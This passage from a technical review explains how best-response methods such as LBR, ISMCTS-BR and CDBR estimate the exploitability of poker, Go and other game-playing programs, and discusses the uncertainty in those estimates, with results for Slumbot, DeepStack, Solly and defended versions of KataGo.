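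The choice of options can also change which program looks safest. Act1 has the lowest losses of the four when LBR considers 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, but by far the highest, more than three times Slumbot's, when LBR considers the same sizes in all rounds. Each figure is a valid lower bound, so it makes sense to try many variants and keep the highest result for each program. But this doesn't give a reliable ranking. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable program in their experiments, but the results show only that LBR won the least from it.

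The LBR settings that work best depend on the opponent. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, ran LBR against a newer version of Slumbot and found that calling through the first two rounds no longer helped. Their best LBR result was 1,388 ± 150 mbb/h, about a third of the 4,020 that LBR had won from the older version. The LBR results alone can't show whether Slumbot improved or its remaining weaknesses are harder for LBR to exploit.

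### A negative result against an exploitable program

Lisý and Bowling's fifth target, Full Cards, shows how badly LBR can fail. The program doesn't group hands. To keep the computation manageable, its developers let it consider only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in, and gave each player 100 big blinds instead of 200. When the responder is also limited to those four actions, the game is small enough to compute a full best response, which wins 90 mbb/h. LBR with the same four actions, calling through the first two rounds, lost 536 ± 87 mbb/h.

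A lower bound of −536 mbb/h adds no information, but the full best response proves that the policy is exploitable, and its result is more than 600 mbb/h higher than LBR's. Part of LBR's loss may come from making it call in the first two rounds, where it couldn't fold even its worst hands. But LBR also lost 424 mbb/h when it could fold in any round, so forced calls don't fully explain the loss.

A more likely cause is LBR's assumption that betting has finished. This makes a call look cheaper than it is, because a competent opponent will often bet again, and LBR must then pay more or give up what it has already paid. Milec and colleagues built a responder that avoids this error. It assumes that both players play perfectly beyond the point where it stops looking ahead. The real target can only do worse than that, so the responder's estimates of its winnings are, if anything, too low. If the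 estimates are computed exactly, the responder never wins less on average than the value of the game.

LBR has no such guarantee. Milec and colleagues confirmed this in Leduc poker, where they could compute true best responses, by running LBR against targets trained with CFR for different numbers of iterations. By 34 iterations LBR no longer made a profit, and training the target further only increased LBR's losses, although CFR policies in Leduc are still measurably exploitable after 100 iterations. LBR therefore stops being informative well before the target becomes unexploitable. In limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues found that LBR can also fall short against very weak play. It recovered 99% of the exploitability of a policy that always calls, which fits LBR's assumption exactly, but only 65% for a policy that acts at random.

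Looking further ahead often helps. Against the newer Slumbot, Milec and colleagues' responder won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/h, more than LBR or the 1,259 won by Timbers and colleagues' learned responder. In Leduc, however, a deeper search sometimes won less than a shallower one, because it found an early mistake to exploit and so avoided a part of the game where the target would have made a much bigger mistake.

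Full Cards was highly exploitable once LBR could use other bet sizes. With 56 sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403 mbb/h. With only five (the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in), it still won 1,849. Full Cards had to round these bets to the few sizes it could handle, and so misjudged how much was at stake. Making it round at random to one of the neighbouring sizes reduced LBR's winnings only to 1,981 ± 224. Schmid's explanation is correct for this program. Depending on the bets allowed, LBR either loses heavily to Full Cards or wins more than three times what it would win from a player who always folds.

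### What LBR's losses to DeepStack show

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that beat professional players at two-player no-limit hold'em by about 490 mbb/h over nearly 45,000 hands. The program computes its play afresh at each decision instead of storing a policy for a simplified game. It looks a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the value of what comes later. Each calculation gives action probabilities for every hand DeepStack could hold, which LBR needs.

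The next table shows LBR's results, in mbb/h, against DeepStack and two of the earlier programs. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| LBR's options | Slumbot | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 522 ± 50 | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Also a pot-sized bet and all-in, last two rounds | 4,020 ± 115 | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 3,763 ± 104 | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
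| 56 bet sizes in the second round, then fold or call | 1,227 ± 79 | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting. Moravčík and colleagues list DeepStack's lower bound as 0 and note that LBR found no positive one. They suggest that either finding DeepStack's weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search or DeepStack is much less exploitable than the earlier programs. They add that the tests don't prove DeepStack is flawless.

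The first two rows are weak evidence that DeepStack is hard to exploit. Full Cards looks about as safe in them, yet it loses thousands to a responder with more bet sizes. If Moravčík and colleagues had run only those two tests, they could not have ruled out a disastrous weakness in DeepStack. The third row is better evidence because unusual bet sizes beat every earlier program but failed against DeepStack, which calculates a reply to the actual bet instead of rounding it. The fourth row tests the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its networks' estimates, and LBR again found no weakness it could exploit.

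These results give good reason to think that DeepStack lacks the particular flaws that LBR exploited in the other programs. They cannot establish an upper bound on its exploitability, because in all four settings LBR could miss a weakness that takes several coordinated actions to exploit, such as building a pot over two rounds to bluff in the fourth.

The size of LBR's loss doesn't measure how safe a program is. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) rebuilt DeepStack and tested their version against LBR limited to folding and calling. Their version won 536 mbb/h, compared with 428 for the original. It then lost to Slumbot by 63 mbb/h over 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 40. An earlier Slumbot had lost 522 mbb/h to the same variant of LBR. The rebuilt program's loss to Slumbot is less than two standard errors from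 zero, but taken at face value, it gives a tighter lower bound on the program's exploitability than LBR did, even though Slumbot made no attempt to exploit this particular program.

Zarick and colleagues nevertheless describe their improved program, Supremus, as less exploitable than DeepStack because it does better against LBR. This doesn't follow, since a more negative bound is no more informative than a less negative one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, make a similar inference about a program they trained by reinforcement learning, which beat LBR by more than 335 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. They accept that this doesn't prove the program flawless, but say it demonstrates that the program aims at low exploitability. Full Cards beat LBR by a larger margin in two settings, yet lost to it by 2,403 mbb/h in another.

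## How does a learned opponent estimate exploitability in large games?

LBR assumes that after its next action the players check and call until the showdown, which is a plausible way for a poker hand to continue. Most games have no equivalent assumption, and even in poker LBR's results depend heavily on its settings. Timbers and colleagues cite one fixed policy against which LBR scored anywhere from −867 to 46 mbb/h, depending on which bets it could make. They replaced the assumption with a neural network trained on games against the target to estimate what each situation is worth to a responder. Their method, ISMCTS-BR (information set Monte Carlo tree search best response), combines this network with a deeper search and uses no poker-specific knowledge. Like any imperfect responder, it gives a lower bound on exploitability.

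### Searching against a frozen target

ISMCTS-BR adapts the training method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. ISMCTS-BR trains against a frozen target rather than an opponent that improves along with it. On each of its turns, it runs many simulations of how the game might continue.

1. It uses Bayes' rule, as LBR does, to work out the probability of every hidden state the target could be in, given the target's policy and its actions so far. It then draws one of these states at random, with those probabilities.
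2. It plays forward from that state. At the target's turns, it draws an action from the target's own probabilities. At its own turns, it picks the action with the highest value of Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)). Here Q(a) is the average result of action a in the search so far, p(a) is the probability the network gives that action, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the situation, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards actions that the network favours and the search has rarely tried.
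3. When the simulation reaches a situation that is new to the search, it stops and takes the network's estimate of the situation's value. If the game has ended, it takes the actual payoff instead. It then updates the averages for every action along the way.
4. After a fixed number of simulations, the responder chooses its real action according to how often the search tried each one.

The search indexes its averages by what the responder can see. Two simulations with different hidden cards therefore share an entry if the responder couldn't tell them apart, which stops the search from planning a different action for each hidden hand.

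ISMCTS-BR differs from earlier versions of this search by using exact probabilities in the first step. The earlier versions drew hidden states from other distributions, so they did not converge to a best response however long they ran. In the three-card example, the responder holds the king, and after a bet the target holds the ace with probability 9/11 and the queen with probability 2/11. Calling is worth 2 × 2/11 − 2 × 9/11 ≈ −1.27, and folding is worth −1, so the responder should fold. A search that drew the two cards equally often would value calling at 0, so it would call every time and lose an extra 0.27 on average. Running more simulations would only bring its estimate closer to that incorrect value.

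The completed games then become training data. For each situation, the network outputs a value v and a list of action probabilities p. Training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²,

where z is the final result of the game, q(a) is the share of simulations in which the search tried action a, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The first term teaches the network to predict results against this target, and the second teaches it to suggest the actions that the search ended up preferring. The next search then starts from better suggestions. The responder's winnings, averaged over the two seats, are the approximate exploitability.

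### Access and cost

ISMCTS-BR requires the target's action probabilities in every hidden state consistent with the play so far. A developer testing a program can usually get these, but an ordinary opponent can't. Timbers and colleagues describe substitutes for harder cases. If the target is slow, one can train a faster imitation of it to use in the simulations. If the target returns only an action, one can estimate the probabilities by querying it repeatedly in the same situation and counting its choices. A poor substitute weakens the responder, but the lower bound remains valid if the responder's final score comes from games against the real target.

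The list of possible hidden states must also fit in memory. This is easy in hold'em, where the target has at most 1,225 possible pairs of cards, but the requirement rules out games with too many hidden states to list.

This method takes a lot of computation. Each experiment used roughly 128 TPU chips (Google's processors for neural networks) to play games and another four to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps, an eighth as many as in the original AlphaZero work. Each step used 2,048 examples, for a total of about 205 million. The network learns the value of situations against one particular policy, so it must be retrained for each new target. Timbers and colleagues usually reported the average result of the last five versions of the network so that a single lucky version would not determine the figure.

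### Checks against exact values

The first test was against random play. ISMCTS-BR won between 95% and 99% of what a best response would win in Leduc poker, in three sizes of Goofspiel (a card game in which players bid for prizes) and on four small maps of Scotland Yard (a board game about chasing a hidden fugitive). It won 90% of that amount in limit hold'em, and it won every game of Go.

Timbers and colleagues then ran ISMCTS-BR against poker policies that ignore their cards. The table shows the share of a best response's winnings that ISMCTS-BR recovered. In no-limit hold'em, both players could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in.

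| Target policy | Leduc poker | Limit hold'em | No-limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Calls or raises with equal probability | 100% | 94% | 95% |
| Always raises | 99% | 89% | 77% |

The 77% is probably too low. Nobody had computed the exact value for that policy, so Timbers and colleagues divided by 50 big blinds per hand, an upper limit on what a responder could win. The 89% in limit hold'em was calculated from an exact value, so the responder fell well short there, even against a very simple policy.

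In limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 3,980 mbb/h against random play, compared with 2,845 for LBR. Against the policy that always calls, LBR was slightly ahead, by 1,155 to 1,135, which fits LBR's assumption. In no-limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per hand from the policy that mixes calls and raises, almost twice LBR's best result of 24.4.

Even a cautious policy wins a lot from a random player, which makes high percentages against random play less impressive. Milec and colleagues calculated how much the most profitable equilibrium policy would win. In four-card Goofspiel, it wins 77% of what a best response would, and the learned responder wins 97%, closing about 87% of the remaining gap. Leduc poker is a more demanding test because the best equilibrium policy wins only 33%, and the learned responder wins 98% there.

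More realistic targets came from stopping CFR+, a faster version of CFR, after ten iterations. These policies respond to the state of the game but still make sizeable mistakes. ISMCTS-BR recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value in the seven Goofspiel and Scotland Yard games. Timbers and colleagues write that the estimates also stayed close to the exact values when CFR+ ran for longer, but that percentages become unstable as exploitability approaches zero. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which scores poker programs by the same kind of percentage, excludes one test opponent from its comparison for this reason. That opponent was so close to equilibrium that a best response would win only about 0.001 per hand, and the percentage would mostly have measured noise.

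For strong targets, comparing the estimate directly with the exact value makes more sense. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, does this with a different learned responder. The researchers took an equilibrium policy for an auction small enough to solve and mixed it with random play in varying proportions to create targets with known exploitability. They trained five responders against each target from different random starting points and plotted the average estimate against the true value. Sampling noise made exploitability below about 0.010 undetectable.

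Based on this calibration, the researchers take an estimate of 0.000 in a much larger auction to mean that the policy's exploitability is below 0.010, rather than that the responder was weak. The calibration doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because mixing in random play spreads small mistakes throughout the game, where a learner can easily find them, while a policy trained in a larger game may have one serious mistake in a rarely visited place. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate remains a lower bound and that nobody has a certified upper bound for the larger auction.

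### The comparison on Slumbot

Timbers and colleagues also tested ISMCTS-BR on Slumbot, a strong no-limit program that LBR had beaten by a wide margin. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/h with the four basic actions available in every round.

LBR had won more than that only when researchers kept it from betting before the third round. Timbers and colleagues conclude that LBR depends on such hand-tuning and that their own method does well without it.

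The comparison is imperfect because the two responders did not play the same program. Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, supplied data files from the 2016 version, but Timbers and colleagues ran them with newer code and a new configuration that Jackson thought was the closest match. The responders also had different bets to choose from, and the 1,259 figure comes without a margin of error.

Milec and colleagues later removed most of these differences. Jackson confirmed to them that they had the same Slumbot strategy as Timbers and colleagues, not the one LBR had originally faced. Against this strategy, LBR with the same four actions won 1,388 ± 150 mbb/h. The learned responder's 1,259 is within that margin, so there is no evidence that either method is better on this target, even though the learned responder took more than 130 specialised chips to train.

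### Two versions of AlphaZero in Go

Go better shows the value of a learned responder because LBR can't play it. Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. One, called MSE, learned to predict the final result of the game, as the original AlphaZero did. The other, called TD25, learned to match its own evaluation from 25 moves later. When the two played each other, MSE won only 23.25% of the games, which corresponds to an Elo rating 207 points below TD25's.

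Yet the responder had more trouble with MSE, winning roughly 20% of its games against it by the end of training, compared with 40% against TD25. Timbers and colleagues conclude that MSE is less exploitable, and they warn that a developer who chose between the two by head-to-head results would pick TD25, the more exploitable version.

The warning is sound in general, but these numbers don't establish it for this pair. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent that wins 20% of games averages −0.6 per game, and one that wins 40% averages −0.2. Both are negative, so neither is a useful lower bound. The match between the two versions is more informative about MSE. TD25 won 76.75% of those games, so MSE's exploitability is at least 0.53, assuming each side played both colours equally often. The 20% and 40% do show that the same amount of training made more progress against TD25.

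Both results were also far too low. AlphaZero runs its own search before each move, and its strength depends on the number of simulations, which was 800 in these tests. Timbers and colleagues used a curriculum, training the responder on easier versions of the task first. It started against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then kept training against 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 simulations. This raised the responder's win rate to about 90%, which implies an exploitability of at least 0.8 out of a possible 1.

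The curriculum probably helped for two reasons. First, an untrained responder that loses almost every game to the full program gets little information about which of its moves were good, and a weaker opponent solves that problem. Second, the curriculum let the responder start learning where its predictions of AlphaZero's replies were accurate. Running AlphaZero's full search for every simulated reply would take a great deal of computation, so ISMCTS-BR's simulations used the action probabilities from AlphaZero's network without any search. Those predictions are nearly right when AlphaZero runs one simulation and get worse as it searches more.

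### Responders that learn without a search

A simpler option is to drop the search and train a responder against the target with ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues include this method, called DRL-BR, in OpenHoldem, their toolkit for testing no-limit poker programs. The responder learns with a standard algorithm such as DQN, which estimates the value of each action, or PPO, which gradually adjusts the probability of each action. It then plays a long match against the target, and its average winnings are the estimate. Li and colleagues recommend scoring the match with AIVAT, which corrects each hand's result for lucky cards and random choices without biasing the average.

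This responder only has to play games against the target, so it works without access to the target's probabilities and doesn't have to list the possible hidden states. But it has to learn from experience what ISMCTS-BR can calculate, such as which cards a bet suggests. Haluška and Schmid's attack on ByteRL shows that the approach can work against a strong program. OpenHoldem provides no comparable evidence, because it tests the exploitability of its own reinforcement learning program with LBR alone.

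Every responder gives a lower bound on exploitability, so one can also train several and keep the best. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for groups of up to thousands of agents, does this for a single agent that deviates while the others follow the target policy. The researchers trained two responders with different reinforcement learning methods and built a third that looks one step ahead. Each had 50,000 practice games. The weaker two won at least 97% as much as the strongest in two environments and at least 94% as much in a third, a simulated battle.

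Close agreement of this kind makes it less likely that one training run failed, though all three could still miss the same weakness. Each result is a noisy average over 1,000 games, so keeping the highest of the three tends to give an estimate that is a little too high. Playing fresh games with the winning responder would remove that bias.

### Looking ahead without retraining

Milec and colleagues' continual depth-limited best response (CDBR) won the most from the newer Slumbot. At each decision, it builds the game tree for the next few actions and fixes the target's real policy there. At the edge of this tree, a value function, usually a neural network, estimates what each situation would be worth if both players continued perfectly. CDBR then uses CFR to find the best plan, takes one action and repeats the process at its next turn. A single backward pass would not be enough, because perfect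 play beyond the edge depends on what the responder does before that point.

The value function does not depend on the target policy, so researchers can train it once per game and use it against any policy. Milec and colleagues note that a value function trained for one specific target would give better results, but retraining it for each new target would take too much computation. ISMCTS-BR does train a new value function for each target.

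In small games, CDBR often needs to look only a short way ahead. The next table shows how much each method won against random play, as a percentage of what a best response would win. Milec and colleagues computed CDBR's value function exactly, an advantage it would not have in a large game.

| Game | ISMCTS-BR | CDBR, 1 action ahead | CDBR, 3 actions ahead | CDBR, 5 actions ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
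| Leduc poker | 98% | 74.4% | 96% | 97.1% |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 90.7% | 100% | 100% |

A random player makes mistakes everywhere, so a short search usually finds one. CDBR has more trouble when the target makes its mistakes later. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) demonstrates this with a simple game of Battleships. Each player hides a one-square ship on a two-by-two board, and they take turns firing at each other's squares. The target fires at random, except that it always leaves the top left square until last. A responder that hides its ship there wins every game. The game's value is 0.25, and CDBR earned only that when its look-ahead contained one or two of the target's moves. This was too short to reveal the gap in the target's firing pattern,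 and CDBR assumed perfect firing after that point, so it rated the top left square no better than any other. It found the winning placement only when it looked three moves ahead.

The 2025 paper replaces the assumption of perfect play with the target's actual behaviour. Where the look-ahead ends, the responder chooses from a few complete policies for the rest of the game. The program estimates each policy's payoff by sampling games against the real target. With four policies to choose from, this method won every game of small Battleships even when looking only one move ahead. If the target's policy is fully known, the calculation is also simpler than CDBR's. The target never adapts, so one backward pass is enough, and in poker the program can consider only the target's possible hands instead of both players'.

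The four responders differ mainly in how they model play in the part of the game they don't search. LBR assumes checking and calling, and CDBR assumes perfect play. ISMCTS-BR and the 2025 method both use the target's real behaviour, which ISMCTS-BR learns in advance and the 2025 method samples during play.

In Leduc poker, the improvement depended on where the target made its mistakes. One target only checked or folded in the first betting round and only bet or called in the second. CDBR won 1 per hand from it, and the new method won 2.3. When the target reversed this order, both methods won 5. Against 1,000 randomly generated policies, the new method raised average winnings only from 2.475 to 2.536, about 2%. It also worked on a five-by-five Battleships board with more than 10⁵⁰ possible courses of play, where it correctly placed a ship in the corner that the target avoided.

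The menu of policies limits what the method can find. In Leduc poker it contained only two, one that checks and folds and one that bets and calls, so a responder can't recognise an opportunity that requires a subtler continuation. Milec and colleagues tested the 2025 method only in Battleships and Leduc poker, so it is unclear whether it would win more from a program like Slumbot than CDBR does.

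### How hard a weakness is to find

A responder's learning curve, which shows how its winnings grow during training, gives a rough indication of how difficult the target is to exploit. Exploitability does not measure how difficult a weakness is to find, as Schmid's comparison of two chess programs showed.

Timbers and colleagues demonstrated this with two Leduc policies. One always folds and has an exploitability of exactly 1, since it gives up its one-chip ante every hand. The other comes from stopping CFR+ after seven iterations and has an exploitability of 1.01. The two are practically the same by their exact values or by a well-trained responder's final estimates, but their learning curves differ. The responder took longer to learn to exploit the CFR+ policy, because staying in the hand is enough to beat a player who always folds, whereas beating the CFR+ policy requires different choices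 with different cards.

This could matter in practice because an attacker with limited time or access is more likely to find the first kind of weakness than the second. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero. If outsiders cannot probe a program extensively, its developer may reasonably give more weight to ordinary match results. Training also produces a responder whose games show where the target goes wrong, which an exploitability figure alone does not.

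A learning curve is harder to interpret than an exploitability value because it depends on the learner as well as the target. In the Go experiments, the same kind of responder appeared to be struggling against full-strength AlphaZero until Timbers and colleagues changed the order of its opponents, and then it won about 90% of its games. A weakness that takes one learner a long time to find may be easy to find for another learner, or for a person who already knows where to look. Learning curves are therefore most useful for comparing targets under identical training, though a different training method could still reverse their ranking.

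## When does a low exploitability estimate mean that a policy is robust?

A low estimate may mean either that the policy is robust or that the responder was too weak to exploit it. To distinguish these cases, we need to know which errors affect the estimate and whether each one raises or lowers it.

### Which errors lower the estimate

Three kinds of error can only lower a responder's expected winnings below those of a best response. The responder may be too weak, for example because its network is too small or because it plans with wrong predictions of the target's replies. Its designers may have restricted its actions, as poker researchers do when they allow only a few bet sizes. Or they may have stopped its training too early. (Removing one of these limits doesn't always raise the estimate, as LBR's results with extra bet sizes showed.)

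Chance in the evaluation games can make the estimate too high or too low. If each game scores 1 or −1, the average has a standard error of up to about 0.03 over 1,000 games and about 0.003 over 100,000. Playing more games reduces this error but not the other three. A tester can measure a poor responder's winnings to two decimal places and still get an estimate far below the target's exploitability.

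The estimate can also be too high or too low if the tester attacks a stand-in for the real target, such as a version that searches less before each move.

### Did Solly improve, or did its responder fall behind?

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) describes Solly, a program that plays a reduced form of Liar's Poker at the level of elite human players. In the three-player version, each player receives three digits, each a 1, 2 or 3, and sees only their own. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s", and each must raise the bid or challenge it. Once everyone else has challenged, the bidder can ask for a count or raise the bid once more. The bidder wins 1 from each opponent if the bid is correct and loses 1 to each if it is wrong.

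Solly learned by playing against itself. To estimate its exploitability, Dewey and colleagues froze it at several points in training and trained a separate responder for each seat, with two copies of Solly in the other seats. Each responder trained with DQN for a million steps, using a small network with three layers of 64 units. The responders won about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against much later versions. A player who won every round with a correct bid would earn 2.

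The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 is too large to be chance. Each figure averages ten tests of 1,000 rounds, and a player can gain or lose at most 2 per round, so the standard error for one seat is at most 0.02. Solly's mistakes may have become less damaging, or they may have become harder to find in a million steps. Solly surely improved, since it went from playing like a beginner to playing competitively against former Wall Street traders. But results against people don't show how much of the fall came from less damaging mistakes.

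Dewey and colleagues tested whether the responder's network was too small. A version with layers four times as wide and larger training batches did not win more, and they conclude that network size was not limiting the responder. That is reasonable, but the wider network learned by the same method, so it could have missed the same weaknesses. They do not report a longer training run or another kind of responder.

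Several tests would help to separate the two explanations:

- Train the responders against late versions of Solly for two, four and eight million steps. If their winnings keep rising, the original responders had fallen behind.
- Start with the responder that beat the earliest Solly and train it against each later version in turn. A similar curriculum raised a responder's win rate against AlphaZero to about 90%.
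- Plant a weakness. Change a late Solly so that it makes one known mistake after a particular sequence of bids, work out what the mistake costs, and see whether a new responder collects that amount.
- Repeat the experiment in a tiny version of the game. With two players who each hold two digits, each a 1 or a 2, there are only eight possible bids, and a program can compute exact best responses to early and late versions.

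The first two tests can show that the responder fell behind, but a negative result is only weak evidence that Solly improved. The last two can provide stronger evidence because they compare the responder with a known answer. Even so, a responder that finds a planted mistake may still miss some natural ones, and a result from the tiny game might not carry over to the larger one.

The experiment does establish that late versions of Solly lose at least about 0.25 per round to an opponent trained against them, but it covers only one such opponent at a time. In a three-player game, two players can hurt the third by helping each other, even unintentionally. When Solly played two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, the copies bid so predictably that their bids revealed their hands. One copy gained 15 points per 100 rounds, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3. Solly's loss was small and the test was exploratory,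 but a single trained opponent's winnings are not an upper bound on what two cooperating opponents could win.

### Keeping the best of several responders

Training runs differ by luck, so one safeguard is to train several responders and keep the best. *NashDreamer* did this for two games that were too large for exact calculation, Goofspiel with 13 cards and Battleship on a five-by-five board. For each seat, it used PPO to train ten responders from different random starting points. Each responder had 3,000 training updates, with 64 games per batch, and then played 100,000 evaluation games. The sum of the highest averages from the two seats is a lower bound on NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. Picking the highest average inflates the result very little because each responder played so many evaluation games.

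Using the best responders instead of the average made a large difference. For the policy that came out least exploitable in Goofspiel, the best responders gave a NashConv of 0.168, while the average over all ten was 0.093. A researcher who trained only one responder per seat could easily have reported an estimate about half as large, and training an eleventh might have raised the estimate above 0.168.

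The targets trained for up to 30,000 updates, ten times as many as the responders. The researchers argue that the responders' shorter training is enough because beating a fixed opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium. To catch cases where it isn't enough, they flag any result in which the responder earns less than the target earns against itself.

A flagged result proves that the search failed, apart from sampling error, because the responder could have copied the target. In the notation used earlier, a best response b₁ must satisfy

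u₁(b₁, π₂) ≥ u₁(π₁, π₂),

since π₁ is one of the policies it could choose. A responder that earns less than the right-hand side has done worse than a policy that was available all along. LBR's losses to Full Cards would fail this check, and so would the AlphaZero responders that won only 20% and 40% of their games. None of the best-of-ten results in *NashDreamer* failed it. When the researchers averaged the ten responders instead, one method's result failed in two of its ten training runs.

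Passing the check proves much less. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the target earns 0 against itself and has an exploitability of 0.3. A responder that plays paper 30% of the time and rock 70% of the time earns 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.02 against the target, so it passes even though it has found less than a tenth of the weakness. An exact copy of the target also passes, no matter how exploitable the target is.

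The researchers warn that their figures are comparable only with others obtained on the same budget. Even then, the responders may find a larger share of one policy's weakness than of another's. In Goofspiel, the NashDreamer policy scored 0.168 and the same learning method without NashDreamer scored 0.356, yet the researchers saw no difference in win rate when the two methods played each other. The lower score is good evidence that the NashDreamer policy is harder for PPO to exploit, but weaker evidence that it is less exploitable overall, because its weaknesses may be of a kind that PPO finds slowly.

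Ten runs of one method can all miss the same weakness. *Mean-Field Diffuser* reduces that risk by using three kinds of responder: PPO, the simpler REINFORCE and a one-step look-ahead. It also checks that more training no longer helped, with winnings changing by less than 1% over the last 50 training iterations. This levelling off and the rough agreement between responders don't establish that the resulting lower bound is tight, although a figure caption calls it tight. A responder can also stop improving because it is stuck, as happened with several of the Go attackers described below.

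### Removing luck from the results

Luck can obscure a policy's strength, as it did in Solly's matches against people. In 100 hands of the three-player game against two elite players, Solly won an average of 0.17 per hand with a standard error of 0.15. That result is compatible with Solly being clearly better than its opponents, equal to them or slightly worse.

AIVAT (the Action-Informed Value Assessment Tool), which OpenHoldem uses to correct for luck, relies on a value function that estimates how much a player will win from each situation. For each card dealt, AIVAT adds a correction to the final result. The correction is the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come, minus the estimated value after the card that did. Suppose that one card remains, and a player will win 9 big blinds if it is good and lose 3 if it is bad, with equal probability. The average is 3. The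 correction is 3 − 9 = −6 after a good card and 3 − (−3) = 6 after a bad one, so the corrected result is 3 either way.

AIVAT weights the possible cards by their true probabilities, so its corrections average to zero whatever the value function predicts. A poor value function removes less noise but doesn't bias the result, as long as nobody adjusts it after seeing the hands it will score. AIVAT can also correct for the evaluated player's own random choices, whose probabilities are also known, but not for the choices of an opponent whose policy is unknown.

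In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) examined 71,439 hands of no-limit hold'em played by 15 language-model agents. AIVAT typically reduced the variance of the results by a factor of 54, which makes the standard error about seven times smaller. This saves money as well as time, because one hand can cost $0.07 to $0.30 in model use.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the evaluator checks the results once, after a number of games fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly and stopping once the results look decisive can save games, but it makes a misleading result more likely. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, an evaluator who stopped at the first favourable interval found a difference between equal players 61% of the time.

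Their method, AV-AIVAT, replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each game, that all contain the true average with 95% probability:

P(μ is in CIₜ for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95.

Here μ is the true average and CIₜ is the interval after t games. Because the guarantee holds for all t at once, the evaluator can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. The evaluator can also keep training the value function during the match, as long as the version that scores each hand was trained only on earlier hands.

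AV-AIVAT reports two such sequences. The asymptotic one adapts to the observed variance, but its guarantee is only approximate for small numbers of hands. To reach a margin of one big blind, it typically needed 74 times as many uncorrected hands as corrected ones. The exact sequence has a guarantee for any number of hands, but its typical ratio was only 1.37. It requires a proven limit B on the size of a corrected result, and its margin after t hands can't be smaller than 4B × ln(40) / t. If B were 200 big blinds, reaching a margin of one big blind would take at least 2,950 hands, even if every hand had the same result. Li and colleagues proved such a limit only for Leduc poker, so their exact results for hold'em illustrate the method but have no guarantee.

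These tools reduce only the error due to chance. Using them, an evaluator needs fewer games to establish that a responder wins 0.25 per round rather than 0.20, but still can't tell whether another responder would win 0.80.

### How defended versions of KataGo fared

Wang and colleagues exposed a weakness in KataGo that years of normal play had not revealed. KataGo's developer and other researchers then trained versions to resist the attack. Each round of testing produced new exploitability estimates that others could check with better attackers.

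The table gives results for the 2022 network and the later ones. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. The last column gives a lower bound on exploitability, calculated from the win rate as before.

| Target | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 0.94 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | none |
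| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 0.82 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | none |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
| Version from nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | none |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 0.56 |

Wang and colleagues reported the May 2023 result. Their original attacker no longer worked against the defended network, but after about 1,155 more GPU-days of training, it won 47% of 400 games. It also won 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000 visits, but with so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 33%.

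Tseng and colleagues obtained most of the later results. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the 27% figure for December 2023. The 91% came from a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more, so testing it only at high visit counts would have underestimated KataGo's weakness at faster settings, and testing it only at 512 visits would have overestimated the weakness at slower ones.

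Some of the defended programs looked safe only because their attackers had stopped improving. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the attackers trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth versions did poorly. But the last attacker beat every version, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had got stuck. A separately trained attacker also levelled off, at a 4% win rate against the final version when it searched with 4,096 visits. The last attacker won 42% of its games against the final version even when that program searched 16 times as much.

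Three rows of the table give no lower bound because the attacker won less than half its games. All three would also fail the self-play check. It would still be a mistake to treat these programs as robust. An attacker that plays ordinary Go badly but wins 42% of its games against a superhuman program must be exploiting a serious error. In the games, we can see the program lose a large group that a human would easily have saved. The games are more informative here than the exploitability estimate, which depends only on how often the attacker wins.

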